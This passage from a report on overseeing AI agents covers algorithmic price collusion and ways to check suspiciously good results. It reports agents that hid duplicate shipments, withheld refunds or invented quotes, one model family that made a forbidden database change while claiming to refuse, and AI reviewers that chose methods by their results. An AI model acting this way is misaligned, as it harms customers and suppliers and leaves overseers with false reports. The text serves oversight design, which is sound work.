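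These tests had no real owner. If there had been one, the bank balance would not have revealed the misconduct, but the e-mails and the models' written reasoning often recorded it openly. Grok 4.7 even wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. An owner with access to these records would have remained unaware only by not reading them.

The victims could have done little to expose the rule-breaking. Suppliers could not check what their competitors charged. Customers knew when they had not received a refund, but they complained to the agent that was withholding it.

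### Higher margins at German fuel stations

The best-known field evidence on this problem comes from Germany, where fuel stations began to use pricing software widely around 2017. The software adjusts a station's prices in response to its rivals' prices. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, released in 2020 and published in 2024.

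The economists did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and reacting to rivals faster. They could do this because German stations must report every price change to a public database. Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the economists used the fact that a brand's headquarters influences whether its stations adopt it.

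Stations with no nearby competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the software. In markets with two stations, margins did not rise if only one adopted it. If both adopted it, margins were about 28% higher than in markets where neither had, according to the 2020 version of the paper. The increase did not begin until about a year after both had adopted.

Higher margins alone would have been weak evidence of collusion, because software can raise profits by predicting demand better, for example by charging more at hours when drivers are in a hurry. But better prediction should also help a station that has no competitors or whose competitors don't use the software. The pattern across markets is therefore more informative than the 28%, and it suggests that the software weakened competition.

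Competition can weaken without an agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that two fuel stations each sell 1,000 liters a day at a margin of 10 cents and earn €100. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other takes a day to respond, the first might sell 1,600 liters at a margin of 8 cents and earn €128. If the other station's software matches the cut within minutes, the first sells about 1,000 liters at that margin and earns €80. Once both owners have fast software, neither gains from cutting prices, so prices can stay high even if the owners have never spoken.

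Software might also learn to behave more like a cartel. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error came to charge above competitive prices. When one algorithm cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, and both gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had told them to do this, and they could not communicate. The year's delay in Germany fits this kind of learning, but it would also fit station managers slowly adjusting their settings.

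In the example above, a 28% higher margin costs drivers an extra 2.8 cents per liter, or €1.40 for a 50-liter tank. A station that still sells 1,000 liters a day gains about €10,000 a year. Few drivers would investigate an extra €1.40, and none could tell from one receipt that competition had weakened.

The station owners probably did not know exactly why they were earning more. They had bought the software to raise profits, so when profits rose, it was easy to conclude that the software worked. An owner could have asked whether the competitor across the road used similar software, but the study contains no evidence about who asked, so it would be unfair to assume that the owners preferred not to know.

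### What landlords knew about their software

The American rental market offers more evidence about what users knew. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. The complaint quotes a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' data, and called this "classic price fixing". If the quotation is fair, that landlord understood the problem and welcomed it. But it is little evidence of what the many other landlords knew, and some of them may have thought they were buying a better forecast.

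RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement would bar its software from using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and would let RealPage train the software on private data only if that data was at least 12 months old. These limits address information sharing, the core of the case. They would not restrict software like that in Germany, which can react to public prices.

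American competition law generally requires an agreement, and using the same software as a competitor is not enough to prove one. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels were free to ignore its recommendations, and the plaintiffs did not allege that it shared the hotels' confidential information among them. The court held that the separate licenses did not by themselves restrain competition.

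This gives an owner a reason not to ask too many questions. A hotel that asks its software supplier which competitors use the product, and how closely they follow its recommendations, may create evidence of a common plan. Like Madoff's clients, an owner can be legally safer knowing less.

Two states have since made their laws stricter. A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts in their initial complaint that tend to rule out independent decisions. That should help victims who can see suspicious prices but not the companies' records.

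New York's law, in force since December 2025, bans landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates them with competitors. It covers reckless disregard as well as knowledge, so a landlord who ignores an obvious risk that the software does this can break the law. But the law applies only to rental housing, and a fuel station owner in New York can still install pricing software without asking why it works so well.

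## Designing AI oversight that also checks good results

If an AI agent improves its owner's monthly results by inventing a supplier's quote, the owner has no reason to investigate. To catch such an agent, a team has to decide which good results to check, and who will check them, before the results arrive. This takes up the reviewers' time, and they will usually find nothing wrong.

### Inspecting a random share of the successes

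The simplest measure is to pick some accepted work at random and examine it closely. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and 50 of them contain a silent defect. The team inspects 5% of the successes, and each inspection of a faulty task has a 39% chance of catching the fault, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed silent defects. If the faults are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

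1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.39)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Inspecting 20% of the successes raises this to about 98%. A team that inspects only failures has no chance of picking any of the 50, because all of them count as successes, though it might still come across one by luck. In *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system written entirely by AI, the agent found 34 defects by reading its own code, typically while looking into a nearby failure. But finding defects this way depends on something else failing close to them.

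The assumption of independence is doubtful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research is likely to contain systematic errors that human reviewers miss, partly because training on human feedback favors work that looks correct to people. The table shows how much independence matters.

| The 50 faulty tasks | Chance of a catch, inspecting 5% | Chance of a catch, inspecting 20% |
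|---|---|---|
| Independent faults, each with a 39% chance of recognition | 63% | 98% |
| Independent faults as hard to spot as the timetable defect (8%) | 18% | 55% |
| One repeated fault that reviewers have a 39% chance of being able to recognize at all | 36% | 39% |

In the last row, reviewers who can't recognize the fault will miss every copy of it, so inspecting four times as much work hardly helps. The team would do better to bring in a reviewer with different knowledge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends better inspections over more auditors. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a deficiency in each one inspected, which gives a 32% chance of finding a given deficiency in one year and about 69% over three.

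Even when the faults are independent, inspecting 5% of the work catches only about one of the 50 faults on average. A team can therefore use random inspection mainly to detect that it has a problem. To find the other 49, someone has to search the rest of the records for the same fault, as Anthropic did after it learned of OpenAI's break-in.

### Examining the method as well as the result

An inspector who looks only at the final answer can approve work that is right by accident. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered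 the shortcut only because they reviewed how a successful run had reached its answer.

Such reviews are slow. In another case that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling more than 7,000 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Checking what an agent changed can be quicker and more reliable than reading its transcript. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared a simulated company's database before and after each of 2,128 runs. One family of models made a change that needed a board's approval while saying it had refused to make it, so a reviewer who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

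Khurdi also found that harmful actions varied from run to run. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time, and ten runs would have missed it about 18% of the time. A clean run is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, especially if the team was hoping for one and stopped testing when it got it.

### Setting limits before the results arrive

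A team can also write down in advance the best result it would find plausible, and agree not to use anything better until someone has explained it. Someone outside the team should be able to check the explanation. With the limit already written down, the people who benefit can't decide afterward that the result was not so surprising. At Barings, a limit on plausible profit, based on how many contracts the exchanges traded, would have forced somebody to ask how arbitrage could earn so much.

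The evidence for such limits is indirect. The economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) point out in *Friend or Foe* that regulators of hiring and lending use group approval rates to decide what to review further, because these rates are easier to observe than whether each decision was correct. Those regulators are looking for discrimination rather than suspiciously good results, but the method is similar.

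Limits don't catch faults that produce believable results. The fly shortcut would have passed, as would the Gujarat auditors' readings just below the legal maximum. People who know the limit can also stay under it, so a team that uses limits still needs random inspection.

### Hiding the result from the analyst

In blind analysis, analysts settle on their method before they can see the result. The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of it in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. According to Stanford News (2015), a computer alters the data so that scientists don't know what they have found until they have mostly finished the analysis.

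An AI developer could use this method to compare a new model with an old one. A colleague labels them A and B at random, and the team decides which test runs to discard and which tests are broken before learning which model is which. If the team knew, it might look for broken tests only when the new model did badly, which would favor the new model.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding takes at least two parties, one to disguise the data and another to design the analysis. This takes little extra effort for a planned comparison but is awkward for everyday work, where the person who asked for a program needs to see whether it runs. Blinding can also hide useful clues, such as a hundredfold speedup that an analyst would otherwise find odd, so the team should check the result against its limits as soon as it is revealed.

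The case for blinding rests more on reasoning than on trials, though it fits the experiment in which partisans judged a study fairly after considering how they would have rated it had it found the opposite result. Blinding does not help when the test itself is faulty and nobody suspects it, as happened at Sakana.

### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A team that inspects 500 tasks and finds no faults can't tell whether the work was good or the inspectors were careless. It can test the inspectors by planting faults and counting how many they catch.

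Airport X-ray systems already insert pictures of guns and explosives into images of real bags, then tell the screener that the threat was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Planted threats may also counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when half did. In the example of 10,000 tasks, only 0.5% are faulty, so a reviewer might check 200 before finding a fault.

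Planted faults also make it possible to estimate how many real faults the other inspections miss. Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted faults, or 40%, and find 4 real ones in 1,000 tasks. Dividing 4 by 40% gives a best estimate of about 10 real faults in those tasks, which means reviewers missed about 6. Dyck and colleagues used the same kind of division to estimate undetected fraud. With only 50 planted faults, the true catch rate could be from about 28% to 54%. The estimate of real faults will also be wrong if they are harder to spot than planted ones. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove any that reviewers miss, or the test will damage the product.

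AI developers have begun to test their automated monitors this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Apollo Research planted failures in records of agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors would miss. According to the paper, nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle the monitors' warnings. It proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the reviewers miss.

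An easier but weaker method is to ask reviewers how thoroughly they checked. Their confidence is a poor guide to whether they caught a defect, but their ratings of their own checking may be more useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 16 participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. These participants had no reason to exaggerate, but employees whose bonuses depended on the answer would soon learn to rate every check as thorough.

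### Reviewers who don't need the result to be good

The Gujarat trial suggests choosing reviewers whose pay and standing do not depend on what they find. That is hard to arrange inside a company. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that managers may press internal auditors to let a scheduled release go ahead. A company could at least have someone outside the product team decide reviewers' promotions, and reward reviewers for catching planted faults rather than for approving work on time.

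An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, gives an idea of how much work this kind of checking takes. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because this would require the stealth of the most skilled humans. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. One of their objections was that the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 because of a single bad software update, which involved no stealth. That example had been public for years, so people who wanted to know how the argument could fail could find it without secret documents. Outside reviewers have their own incentive to find faults, but a developer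 can check a counterexample like this one for itself.

Rotating reviewers takes little extra effort. A team could ask each new reviewer to re-examine a random sample of what the previous one accepted. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to rotate, and propose that auditors test people as well as products. The people responsible for AI-written work would have to explain it at short notice, without help from an AI. If they could not, any release that depended on that work would be delayed.

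Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a developer's projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. This assumes that an audit always detects poor understanding. If audits detected it only 39% of the time, the developer would need 45 of them for the same chance. No developer has tried the scheme yet, but it addresses a weakness in oversight, since people who don't know how a system works can't explain why its results are so good.

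### Hearing from people outside the team

The people an agent harms have a better reason to complain than its owner does. The closest evidence that outsiders' reports would help comes from *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which covers 22 incidents in one working AI system. People who checked the output from a user's perspective caught about 70% of the incidents, while automated tests caught almost none of the failures that produced plausible but false output. This evidence comes from only one system, and its users were not necessarily people it had harmed.

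A complaint is useful only if it reaches someone other than the agent. In the vending simulations, refund requests went only to the agent. A company could put a contact address in every message its agent sends and have a person outside the sales team read the replies. Most complaints will probably be trivial or mistaken, and reading them takes time. Complaints also won't reveal harms that the victims can't see, such as a slightly higher price for fuel.

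### Can AI systems do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer has no bonus at stake and could inspect every success instead of 5%. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human code reviewers entirely, because people who can't keep up with an agent's output approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. This complaint about human reviewers is fair, since Bodkin and colleagues found that people in open-source AI projects wrote roughly half as many comments per line of code reviewed in 2026 as in early 2024.

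AI reviewers can be good at finding faults. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This gap is worrying because agents that skip the hard parts of a task leave omissions behind. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have scored 100.

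Agents seem to be much worse at checking their own work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents that had made an error at one stage of a project failed to notice it in 95% of the stages that followed. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents wrote programs and checks to detect when those programs failed. The checks that OpenAI's Codex wrote missed 52% to 89% of failures in four of the five areas tested.

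*TinyMonOS* describes a fault that made the computer calculate the wrong position for items in a list. The code that stored the items and the code that read them back used the same wrong position, so the items came back correctly and the fault went unnoticed. Similarly, a model that reviews the work of another copy of itself may make matching mistakes. Litvak's results suggest using several different models, since their blind spots only partly overlap.

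An AI reviewer can also favor a conclusion without gaining from it. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents 20,000 invented medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labeled the exposure alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others, but kept the data the same. A correct analysis showed harm, while an incorrect one, which adjusted for events that came after the exposure, made the harm look smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, which had earlier rated alcohol as a much more likely cause than vaccination, preferred the incorrect analysis in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs.

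The agents might have had a sensible reason to treat vaccination and alcohol differently, for example if they lead to different kinds of follow-up care. Yang tested this with new data in which the correct analysis showed no harm and the incorrect one made harm appear. Two of the other agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, had used the incorrect analysis more often for vaccines in the original data. With the new data, they sometimes used it for alcohol and never for vaccines. They seem to have chosen a method partly based on the result it gave.

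Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but it concerns what the agents already believed, not what they stood to gain. Like the test-strip experiment, it can't show that having something to gain affects reasoning. It still matters for oversight because a reviewer that expects a leading model's work to be sound might look for reasons to accept it.

The study also suggests some remedies. The fourth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, never preferred the incorrect analysis in either dataset, and often applied a fixed rule whatever the result. Clearer instructions about what to measure, and about which events came after the exposure, narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2's conclusions on alcohol and vaccines from 88 percentage points to 54. A team could therefore give an AI reviewer explicit criteria and hide which model did the work and how well it scored. This information is easier to hide from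 an AI system than from colleagues, who hear about results in conversation.

The best arrangement for now is probably to have several different AI models inspect everything and people inspect a random sample of the work the models approve. If people looked only at what the models flagged, they would never learn what the models miss.

### Limiting an AI whose aims are unknown

All these measures depend on somebody noticing a fault. Fudenberg and Liang study what a person can do without noticing one, by limiting in advance how much an AI can decide and what it knows. In their model, the AI is either fully on its user's side or fully against them, and the user can't tell which.

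Their main example works well with 18 patients. A treatment would help 8 of them and harm the other 10, but the doctor doesn't know who is who. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. If the doctor lets a fully informed AI pick 8 patients to treat, a friendly AI picks the 8 who benefit and scores +8, while a hostile one picks 8 who don't and scores −8. A cautious doctor who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 values this at

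(5/8) × (−8) + (3/8) × 8 = −2,

which is worse than treating nobody. A lower quota doesn't solve the problem. With a quota of 4, the two outcomes are +4 and −4, and the value is −1.

Now suppose the doctor gives the AI only information that can't single out patients who are almost sure to be harmed. Whatever group it picks, at least a third will benefit. The doctor also sets a quota of 3. A friendly AI can still find 3 patients who benefit and score +3, but a hostile one must include at least one of them and scores −1. The value is

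(5/8) × (−1) + (3/8) × 3 = +0.5,

so using the AI is now worthwhile.

The quota alone reduced the possible gain and loss equally, while restricting the information reduced the loss by more. Fudenberg and Liang show that when most people would not benefit from a treatment, the user should let the AI identify clear successes but may need to limit how well it can identify clear harms. When most people would benefit, the reverse holds. They also find that a cautious user should rely on the AI mainly when the odds of success make treating and not treating about equally good. When the right choice is already fairly clear, the AI can add little and could do a lot of damage.

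For a purchasing agent, this might mean capping the number of contracts it can sign each month and withholding information that it could use mainly to exploit suppliers. These limits would give the owner some protection even if the owner enjoyed the profits and asked no questions. But the model assumes that the user can choose information with known limits, and it is hard to know in advance what a clever system could infer from a given set of facts. Real systems are also more likely to be partly misaligned than wholly hostile, and their users can learn from experience, which the model leaves out. The theory is more useful for explaining why a cap alone is not enough than for setting a company's caps.

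### When a check is worth its cost

Inspecting 500 of the 10,000 tasks would take 90 hours at 10.8 minutes each, the average time Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent when they caught a defect. If an hour costs $100 (an invented figure), the team pays $9,000 to catch about one fault. That is too much for an isolated bug that would have cost $500 to repair later. But if the fault is one of 50 copies, and a search of the records finds the rest, the inspections cost $180 per fault. Random inspection is therefore most useful for agents that repeat the same kind of work many times, and for work where one fault could be very expensive.

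Limits create false alarms. Suppose a team gets 1,000 results, 10 of which are false, and half of the false results and 2% of the sound ones exceed its limit. The team will have to explain about 25 results, only 5 of which are false. Raising the limit might reduce this to 2 false results and 2 sound ones, but the team wouldn't check the other 8 false results. The lower limit seems better if an explanation takes an hour, and the higher one if it takes a week. People who get too many false alarms also learn to dismiss warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with valid ones.

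Better oversight tools may save people time without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Whether the team should check work before or after releasing it depends on whether it can undo the work. It can release an internal report at once and inspect it the next day. It should hold back payments, deletions and messages to outsiders until someone has checked them, because a later inspection can't reverse the harm. Checking every message would slow an agent that sends thousands a day, so its owner might reasonably hold only those that make a promise or a factual claim about money.
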